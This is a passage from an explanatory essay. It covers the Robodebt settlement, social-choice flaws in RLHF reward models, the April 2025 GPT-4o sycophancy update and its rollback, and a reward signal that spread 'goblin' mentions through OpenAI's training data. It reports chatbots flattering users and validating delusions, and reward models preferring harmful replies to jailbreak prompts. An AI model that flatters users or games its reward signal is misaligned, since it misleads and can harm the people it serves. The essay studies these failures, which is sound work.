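Victims began a class action on the same day. In 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose an important part of the case, ministers agreed to refund A$746 million and cancel the remaining averaged debts. A first settlement added about A$112 million. The royal commission then uncovered documents the victims' lawyers had never seen, and two victims sought to reopen the case. This led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, which Beach approved on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people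 had registered for a share, and the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The last individually assessed payments are due by the end of July 2028.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and the Australian Government accepted 56 of them, at least in principle. Many would correct the whole pipeline by stopping officials from disposing of warnings as they had before. The commission recommended that Cabinet proposals come with any legal advice on whether the law has to change, and that departments record why within three months if they leave legal advice in draft. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings and that outside experts be able to inspect the rules that automated systems apply.

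These measures make it harder to protect a bad target in secret, but a government can still set one. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, thought the public service could become strong enough to prevent another Robodebt only if the ministers in power wanted it to, because "culture is set from the top down".

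## One reward model trained on many raters

A reward model reduces the judgements of many raters to one score for each reply, and a chatbot then learns to earn high scores. This erases differences between raters, much as Robodebt's program erased differences between fortnights by spreading a person's income evenly over a year. Engineers usually treat fitting the model as a statistical problem of estimating what raters want from their noisy choices. But when raters want different things, it also amounts to counting votes, under a rule that perhaps nobody on the team chose.

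### The voting rule inside the training

The formula with which OpenAI's researchers turned scores into predicted choices is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the authors of a paper of 1952. Turned round, it gives the gap between two replies' scores that fits the share P of raters who prefer A to B:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 80 per cent of raters choose A, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. With only two replies, the model can always match the votes exactly. With three it often can't, as an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows. Five people rank three colours. Two of them like red best, then green, then blue. The other three like blue best, then red, then green. The best-fitting scores put red about 0.31 above blue and green about 1.24 below blue, which leads to these predictions:

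| Comparison | People who choose the first colour | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red or green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue or green | 60% | 78% |

Every prediction is wrong, but the average win rates are the same in both columns, at 70 per cent for red, 60 per cent for blue and 20 per cent for green. So red gets the highest score, although three of the five people prefer blue to red.

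Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that this happens in general. Standard preference learning ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer a reply to another, averaged over all the other replies. This is the same rule as giving points for each place in a ranking, because an option's place on a rater's list depends on how many rivals it beats. Under this rule, red has 7 points, blue 6 and green 2.

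The proof is short. Training adjusts the scores until no small change would improve the fit. At that point, the following holds for every reply A:

sum over rivals C of the predicted P(A preferred to C) = sum over rivals C of the actual P(A preferred to C)

If the left side were smaller than the right, raising A's score would improve the fit, and if it were larger, lowering the score would. A reply with a higher score always has a higher predicted average win rate against the other replies, so ranking replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by how often they actually win.

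This assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any reply any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results in the 1920s in their survey of voting theory applied to chatbots, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They also note that many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair before they train the reward model. The model then ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. This can change the winner, and in this example it puts blue first.

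### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example, because developers usually pool everyone's choices anonymously. Others are the instructions a rater was following and the mistakes people make when tired.

In the paper's main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, using feedback from its customers. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users are slightly better off, but students who need the grants may never hear about them.

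Some invented numbers show the problem. Let X be an answer that leaves out the grants and Y one that includes them.

| Users | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 80% with high incomes | 1 | 0.9 |
| 20% with low incomes | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.92 |

If all users choose the answer they value more, X wins 80 per cent of the votes and scores 1.39 higher than Y. But Y is worth more on average, because each high-income user loses only 0.1 with Y, while each low-income user loses 1 with X.

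The votes do not record how strongly each rater prefers one option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from such votes. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, and B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half. The average value of B is 1, so B is better. If B is instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the second, its average is −1 and A is better. The raters split evenly in both cases, so the votes are identical.

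Real choices contain a little more information about how strong people's preferences are, because people waver between options they value about equally. Suppose that all users in the grants example choose at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own values as the scores. X then wins only about 47 per cent of the time, so training favours Y. If we multiply all the values by ten, the users become much more decisive and X wins about 58 per cent of the time, because their choices now reveal less about the strength of their preferences.

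Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the reward model as the taste of a "mythical" user, invented to explain everyone's choices at once. They measure the harm by a ratio called distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method achieves. In the grants example, it is 0.92/0.80, or 1.15. If each rater makes one comparison and β, which stands for how decisive raters are, is large, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about β/2.

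This matters little if raters agree and only make mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking matches the average values if the errors are random and follow the same pattern for every reply. Problems arise when some replies divide people more than others do.

### Two instructions in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on data that Anthropic had published. Raters chose the more helpful and honest of two replies in one part of the data, and the less harmful reply in the other. Pooling the two parts without recording which instruction applied creates hidden context.

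The researchers trained reward models from Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using each part separately and both together. They then collected 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. Each pair contained a safe reply and a harmful one. The researchers counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher, and how often it agreed with raters about which of two replies to an ordinary request was more helpful.

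| Reward model | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per reply | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, average used | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of scores, low end used | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The harmlessness model did no better than chance on helpfulness. The combined model did nearly as well as the helpfulness model, but it scored the harmful reply higher in a quarter of the pairs.

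The last two rows use distributional preference learning, which produces a range of possible scores for each reply. A wide range suggests that raters judged such replies by different standards. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The harmful reply had a higher average score than the refusal but also a wider range, and the refusal scored higher at the low end. Comparing replies by the low ends of their ranges roughly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with the ordinary combined model and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. A second version, which describes the range by its mean and variance, reduced the rate to 20.3 per cent.

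The method can also detect hidden context that nobody recorded. In the mean-and-variance version, the text of the replies accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent on the two datasets combined.

The experiment deliberately exaggerates the problem. In the original data, most prompts in the harmlessness part were provocations, so a model could infer from the prompt which standard to apply. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data according to the opposite instruction. They tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot on the results. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a more recent method that also learns a range of scores. The method discards labels that logically contradict one another, but keeps cases in which raters agree on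 which reply is better and disagree about how good or bad the replies are.

### Raters who vote tactically

Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that RLHF does too. Suppose two of the three people who like blue best pretend to like red least. Red falls from 7 points to 5, green rises to 4, and blue wins with 6. Like Judge 1, who could change a verdict by denying that there was a contract, they get what they want by lying about a question they care less about.

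Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that two methods designed for raters with diverse preferences were also open to manipulation. With one of them, a single dishonest rater could make the result almost arbitrarily bad by feigning a strong preference about a feature of the replies that nobody, including that rater, cared about.

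Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any training method that never rewards raters for lying can do k times worse than the best method when there are k raters. Their proof uses a classic theorem about voting: a rule that never rewards lying must either let one fixed voter decide or always choose between the same two options. They propose a compromise that estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median. A rater who is already above the median cannot move it by exaggerating further. Under some additional assumptions, raters then gain very little by lying, and the result approaches the best possible as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

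Few raters are likely to try this. A contractor sees a few pairs of replies, does not know how others are voting, and may never use the chatbot. The risk is greater when a company trains on feedback from its users, some of whom may care strongly about what the chatbot tells other people.

### How training enlarges a small bias

An honest bias can do more damage than a lie if many raters share it. How much damage depends on the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to the original model during reinforcement learning. If λ is the weight of this penalty, the ideal solution is:

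new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(r/λ)

Now compare two kinds of reply that differ only in a bonus b that one of them receives. Everything else cancels out, which leaves:

new odds = old odds × e^(b/λ)

Suppose that raters choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal replies 55 per cent of the time. Flattery then adds ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, to the reward. If the penalty λ is 0.1, the odds of a flattering reply increase by a factor of e^2.0, or about 7.4. A model that originally flattered users in 10 per cent of its replies, at odds of 1 to 9, would now do so in about 45 per cent, at odds of 7.4 to 9. These numbers are illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to the penalty. With λ at 1, flattering replies would rise to 12 per cent, and at 0.05 they would reach 86 per cent.

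No rater in this example wants a chatbot that flatters people half the time, and few would notice a leaning of 55 to 45 in their own choices. The same 55 per cent could also come from a tenth of the raters always choosing flattery while the rest choose at random, and the reward model would learn the same bonus. Leanings in opposite directions cancel out, but hiring more raters with the same leaning only makes the estimate of the bonus more precise. The pipeline can produce this result even when every part of it works well.

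Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this mechanism for replies that agree with a user's false belief. They also looked for the bonus in public reward models, using factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts.

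The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the chatbot agree with more mistakes on the prompts where agreement earned a bonus, and correct more mistakes on the others. Optimisation therefore strengthens whatever tendency the scores favour, including a tendency towards the truth. Its effect also depends on how common flattering replies were to begin with. With the same bonus and penalty as before, a model that started with 1 per cent flattering replies would end up with about 7 per cent.

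Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough from the reward for agreement to return agreement to its original rate. In the flattery example, this means subtracting 0.20. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained chatbot that restores the original rate. However, the correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a chatbot may learn to exploit a detector's mistakes. It also leaves the raters' bias in place. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is stronger when the same person writes the question and judges the replies, because that person may share the misconception in the question. If they are right, having different people write the questions and judge the replies would reduce the raters' bias.

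Word choice shows how slight a shared taste can be. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue 9,853 scientific abstracts. One version had learned from human preferences and the other had not. The first used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words and the second about 0.6 times, an increase of more than 8,300 per cent. (The lower figure amounts to only one or two uses in the whole sample, so the exact percentage means little.)

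Juzek and Ward then asked people, mostly in Africa, to choose between pairs of abstracts with similar content and length. One abstract in each pair had more of the words that had become more common after training. In 4,039 ratings, people chose that abstract 52.4 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.1, a preference of that size would multiply the odds by about 2.6. That is a large effect for such a weak preference, but much too small to explain the rise of "nuanced". When the abstract with more of these words included "nuanced", people chose it only 46.6 per cent of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a shared preference for this style than of why any one word became more common. The two versions of Llama also differed in other parts of their training, though Juzek and Ward think these differences are less likely causes.

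Juzek and Ward do not assume that the chatbot is misaligned. Its vocabulary may suit the raters, many of whom live in Africa or Asia, but annoy readers elsewhere. The effect could grow if developers train models on a chatbot's output.

### Whether disagreement is only noise

Companies could solve most of these problems by collecting more ratings if raters differed only through carelessness. Carelessness is common. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of their 400 participants, who had rated too few pairs, failed attention checks or answered too fast to have read the texts. But *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that even an attentive rater may have no preference to report. Some ratings express stable views, some express views people form on the spot because someone asked, and some express no view.

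Raters often disagree on principle. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreements among experts who rated AI systems for safety in mental health to their different frameworks and norms. If two schools of therapists disagree about how a chatbot should respond to someone in distress, more ratings will only give a more exact measure of how many raters belong to each school. Somebody still has to decide which school the chatbot should follow, or when it should follow each.

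Developers make such decisions whether they mean to or not. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research by Ali and colleagues in which the raters' demographics, the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement all affected the trained model's behavior. It also cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. A company that hires different raters corrects some members of the pipeline but keeps the same rule for combining their ratings.

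### What a different rule would cost

There is a good case for Borda count's choice of red, although *Jackpot!* calls it counterintuitive because most people prefer blue. Red is everyone's first or second choice, while blue is the last choice of two people out of five, so a company that wants a chatbot few people dislike might reasonably choose red. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours widely acceptable replies over replies that a narrow majority likes and others strongly oppose. Critics usually complain that this produces bland replies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also lists failures to respond to majorities among the flaws that RLHF inherits from Borda count.

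Borda count gives extreme preferences less weight than an average of values would. This hurts the low-income students in the grants example, but Siththaranjan and colleagues see some merit in it, because a chatbot that always deferred to whoever cared most could be dangerous.

The best-studied alternative is Nash learning from human feedback. Instead of scoring replies, it looks for a chatbot whose replies would win at least half of their comparisons against those of any rival. Sometimes no single reply can do this. Most raters may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each rater is consistent, much as the majority views in List and Pettit's court can contradict one another. A ranking by score cannot match all three majority preferences. Nash learning trains the chatbot to give each of the three replies some of the time, so its behaviour still reflects some of the disagreement.

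Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning has the lowest worst-case distortion any method can achieve, about β/2, compared with at least about β for Borda count. When training also limits how far the chatbot can move from the original model, the worst case for ordinary RLHF grows exponentially with β, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. These results concern the least favourable populations and do not show how much typical users would gain. Nash learning would also always choose blue in the colour example. In the grants example with decisive users, it would choose X, so the low-income students would be no better off.

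Borda count also lets a losing option affect which other option wins, a weakness that matters more for chatbots than for elections. If we remove green, which is nobody's favourite, from the colour example, blue beats red by three votes to two. Adding a second shade of green would instead increase red's lead. Chatbots produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of paraphrases in the training data can affect which of the other answers wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to replies with many near-duplicates, but somebody still has to decide how similar two replies must be to count as duplicates.

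A reward model may not even carry out Borda count faithfully. The theorem assumes that it can score each reply independently, but a real model scores all replies with the same parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. They construct cases in which every voter prefers one reply and the best-fitting model still scores the other higher. This happens because very common comparisons, or those involving large differences, can outweigh a small difference on which every voter agrees. Ge and colleagues had shown this for the simplest models in 2024. Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible models, including neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width, do not reliably prevent it.

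Their examples are artificial and keep the model's representation of text fixed, whereas developers often train that too. It is unclear how often real reward models fail in this way. Hollender and Kraiczy also found a partial remedy that doesn't require changing the training method. In an idealised setting, the simplest models respect unanimous preferences if the training data contain comparisons of equal size, spread evenly in all directions. Developers might therefore prevent some of these errors by choosing more carefully which replies to compare.

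All these methods still give everyone the same chatbot. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes making a chatbot's behaviour reflect groups in proportion to their size. If the admissions chatbot gave answer X 80 per cent of the time and Y 20 per cent, regardless of who was asking, the average value would be 0.824, slightly better than the 0.80 from always giving X but worse than the 0.92 from always giving Y. If it gave each user the answer that user valued more, the average would be 1, which is higher than any change to the voting rule could achieve here without knowing who is asking.

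Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised chatbots may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. That danger seems greater for politics than for financial aid. The admissions chatbot could ask whether the student expects to need help paying for college.

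## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

A chatbot's users can help train it, as hired raters do. ChatGPT's users can mark a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and in April 2025 OpenAI turned these marks into a new reward signal for an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated chatbot flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, a term that also covers agreeing with people to please them.

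### From launch to rollback

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects, including replies that fuelled people's anger or urged them to act on impulse.

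By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two accounts of the update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, published on 2 May, it explained what had gone wrong in training and why nobody had stopped the release.

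### How useful signals can reward a bad reply

An update to ChatGPT combines many small changes to training, which engineers first test separately. This one included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

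OpenAI has not given the actual scores or weights in either account, but some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.7 and user feedback 0.3, the honest reply wins:

honest: 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76

flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

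At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the honest reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. The honest reply still leads by the same margin on the primary signal, and users' ratings of both replies haven't changed. The flattering reply scores higher overall once the primary signal's weight falls below about 0.64.

Flattering replies can become more common even before they score higher than the alternatives, because training responds to the size of the gap between two scores. With the penalty of 0.1 from the earlier example of rater bias, this change of weights would triple the odds of a flattering reply.

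The same example shows how two changes can each pass their own tests but fail when combined. Suppose one team raises the weight of user feedback to only 0.35. Another team improves the chatbot's memory, which makes its flattery more personal, so users rate the flattering reply 1.0 instead of 0.9.

| Change | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| More weight on feedback | 0.72 | 0.705 |
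| Better memory | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Each team could truthfully report that the model still favored honesty with its change alone. Neither change is at fault by itself, so checking the alignment of each part doesn't establish that the combination is aligned. Testing the combined model would reveal the problem only if the tests measured flattery. Memory's role here is partly a guess, since OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

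### What the release checks measured

OpenAI did test the combined model, in several ways:

| Check | What it measured | Result | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | Evidence to weigh |
| Safety tests | Mostly help given to malicious users, plus replies about suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions | Could block a launch |
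| Hands-on testing | How the model felt to experienced staff | Some thought it slightly off | Evidence to weigh |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs, choices between replies, and usage | Users liked it | Evidence to weigh |

None of these tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination (false statements that a model invents), but it mostly used them to track progress rather than to stop launches.

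The user trial was a weak check on this update because it counted some of the same things the new reward signal rewarded. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups should do well in a trial that counts them. The cockpit had a similar weakness, since both pilots got their speeds from the same card.

The hands-on testers had a more independent view. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, report that staff called the winning version HH. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests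 and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Perhaps the testers meant the same thing, but the wording matters because a warning about tone is easier to overrule than a warning about a known danger.

Either way, the testers had no measurements and could not veto the launch. The people deciding on the launch had to weigh a few colleagues' impression against figures that seemed to show what users preferred. Trusting the figures was defensible, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users and a handful of designers in San Francisco may well have unusual taste. Unlike the officials who buried warnings about Robodebt, OpenAI's staff heard the objection, but they gave it too little weight.

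OpenAI now says launching the update was "the wrong call". The decision in effect applied an aggregation rule, perhaps an unwritten one, that good metrics outweigh testers' bad impressions if no safety test fails. Letting any experienced tester stop a launch would have blocked this update, but it would also have delayed some harmless ones, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers' doubts turn out to be mistaken.

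### Whether the whole was pursuing approval

Up to 25 April, the pipeline's behaviour closely fits the goal of winning users' approval. The training rewarded approval, the trial measured it, and the company released the version that won the most. OpenAI had also come to treat how often people returned to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure. A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches this because people return to things they find useful.

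OpenAI may have rolled back the update because it wanted something better than approval, but a company that cared only about approval would also have withdrawn it, since the most vocal users hated it. Cases in which people like something that is bad for them are more informative.

The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and staff called it GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sycophancy had therefore been increasing before the April update, and the rollback removed only the latest increase.

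Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. Such reports cannot establish how many of these crises were caused by flattery. OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress, so the pipeline could not adapt to a harm that nobody in it was measuring.

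Usage figures would not have filled this gap. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This may be because unhappy people use it more, but either way, a high return rate is poor evidence that users are doing well.

OpenAI's later decisions are mixed evidence of how far it was pursuing users' approval. In August 2025, it made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusions, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. A company that pursued only approval would probably not have chosen this. Later that month, OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" in response to feedback and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier'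 with a big personality update*). In October, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

The best-fitting goal is therefore user approval within limits. Staff tighten those limits after harm becomes visible and test them again when users complain. This description predicts both GPT-5's cooler tone and the warmer revision. It applies to the company and its training process together, not to the chatbot with its weights fixed.

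### Whether a published intention is the members' intention

When the update launched, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic", as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out. If this instruction expresses what the pipeline's members wanted, the update was a clear case of a system departing from their intentions.

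OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company writes the Spec. Any employee can propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and people from several departments approve the final version, so it isn't just one executive's opinion. The Spec also commits OpenAI to training models for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does them no good.

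Even so, staff can accept such a document while pursuing other goals in their daily work, such as raising ratings or getting users to return. Users click thumbs-up to say they liked a reply, and most have probably never read the Model Spec. The staff who approved the launch are harder to judge because they knew of the testers' doubts and the general risk, but they could accept that risk without intending the result.

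The Model Spec works better as a promise. Pettit's point about groups with an authorised voice applies here, because outsiders can hold OpenAI to what it has published without knowing what each employee wants. However, although OpenAI treats training that contradicts the document as "a serious bug", it may fix the bug by changing either the model or the document, so anyone using the Model Spec as a standard has to watch for changes in it. The document also covers only how models behave, not the whole product, so a company could follow it sincerely and still not have settled who may stop a release.

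### Repairs to the parts and to the whole

Several of the repairs OpenAI promised in its two accounts each act on one part of the pipeline. The new system prompt and the rollback changed the chatbot. The company also planned to refine its training to reduce sycophancy, make its models more honest, and add a sycophancy test to its release process. Such a test would probably have caught the April update, but it detects only sycophancy.

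The promised changes to the release process go further. OpenAI said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only an impression and the user trial looks good. It would give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It would also announce small updates and their known limitations, so that outsiders know what to look for. These changes could catch faults that nobody has identified yet, but they depend on managers being willing to delay a popular model because a few colleagues dislike it.

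OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This affects the whole pipeline because it changes how the signals combine. It should reduce flattery that people tire of, but it would not help users who remain satisfied with a chatbot that confirms their delusions. Offering several personalities has the same limitation, because users who enjoy flattery can choose the personality that flatters them most.

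Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was a problem for the whole industry and that solving it fully would require substantial changes in how companies develop and train models.

### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5 by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that system prompts are easy to edit but affect a model's behaviour less than training does. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying users.

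These are large improvements, but we would expect a model to do well on a measure similar to the one it trained on. The live figures are more convincing because they come from ordinary conversations, though they still depend on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy. The repair also has the same structure as the original problem, because OpenAI added another signal to the mixture and its effect depends on its weight relative to the others.

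In October 2025, OpenAI also reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unwanted replies to people in distress by 65 to 80 per cent. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to its release notes.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec as a whole, using 596 prompts and another model as the judge. GPT-4o complied on 72 per cent of the prompts, GPT-5 Instant on 82 per cent and the later GPT-5.3 Instant on 84 per cent. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because a trivial lapse counts as much as a dangerous one.

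There is less information about user feedback. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had "changed how we use feedback" and was trying to measure long-term usefulness. Users' choices still had an influence, since the program that decides which GPT-5 model answers a question learns partly from which replies people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an update to ChatGPT released that August, describes a safer use of feedback. OpenAI collected conversations in which users had pointed out factual errors, then had a model with web access check the new chatbot's answers to the same prompts. Users' complaints determine which questions the test contains, but a flattering answer gets no credit for pleasing them.

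OpenAI has also changed its release checks. Before launching GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. This shows how a model would behave in ordinary use before anyone depends on it. But because the test replaces only the last reply, it cannot show how a person would change over weeks of talking to the new model, which is what OpenAI overlooked in April 2025.

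The August 2026 update tested the new approach. In OpenAI's deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7 per cent with the previous model to 90.1 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. A trial with real users showed no increase in bad replies, so OpenAI launched the model and promised to investigate why the two tests gave different results.

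As in 2025, OpenAI gave a live trial more weight than a warning from another check. This time the trial looked for harmful replies instead of counting how many people were pleased, which makes it much better evidence. But dangerous conversations about self-harm are rare, so a trial can easily miss a small increase in them. OpenAI had promised to block launches on indirect evidence even when user trials looked good, and this decision is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of that promise.

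OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must now pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced the tests in response to a security incident and the model's hacking ability. They check whether the model respects restrictions, not whether it flatters people.

Sycophancy may be getting worse across the industry. Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed over time. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown, including the tendency to agree with users. OpenAI's figures compare only its own models, so they are consistent with this finding. Measuring sycophancy also does not reveal habits that nobody has thought to measure, such as the tendency to mention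 goblins that OpenAI later traced to another of its reward signals.

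## How goblins spread through OpenAI's training data

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. Staff began checking its replies for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to count those words too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but these increases did not seem alarming at the time.

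Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and in April 2026 OpenAI explained why. Training for one rarely used feature had rewarded them, and the habit had spread to the rest of ChatGPT, where it continued after the feature ended.

### From a personality to a habit

The feature let users choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option was "Nerdy". For users who chose it, OpenAI used a system prompt to instruct ChatGPT to be a playful, wise mentor and to make fun of pretension. OpenAI also trained its models for this role with a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style.

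Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt explains part of the difference, because a model told to be playful may well mention goblins more often. To see whether training contributed, staff had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compare outputs that contained creature words with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Nobody had intended this, but it may have happened because whimsical metaphors are an easy way to sound playful.

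The rest of OpenAI's explanation describes a feedback loop. Some of the playful replies that earned high scores contained goblins, so reinforcement learning made goblins more common in the replies the model wrote during training. Staff then reused some of these replies in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Imitation doesn't need a reward, so the model learns to mention goblins along with everything else in those answers. It then starts its next round of reinforcement learning mentioning goblins more often, which gives the reward more chances to reinforce them.

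OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but goblin mentions also rose without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. To use invented numbers, if mentions tripled from 30 to 90 per thousand replies with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.4 to almost 1.2 without it. This suggests that training made the word more likely everywhere, not just in nerdy conversations.

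### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

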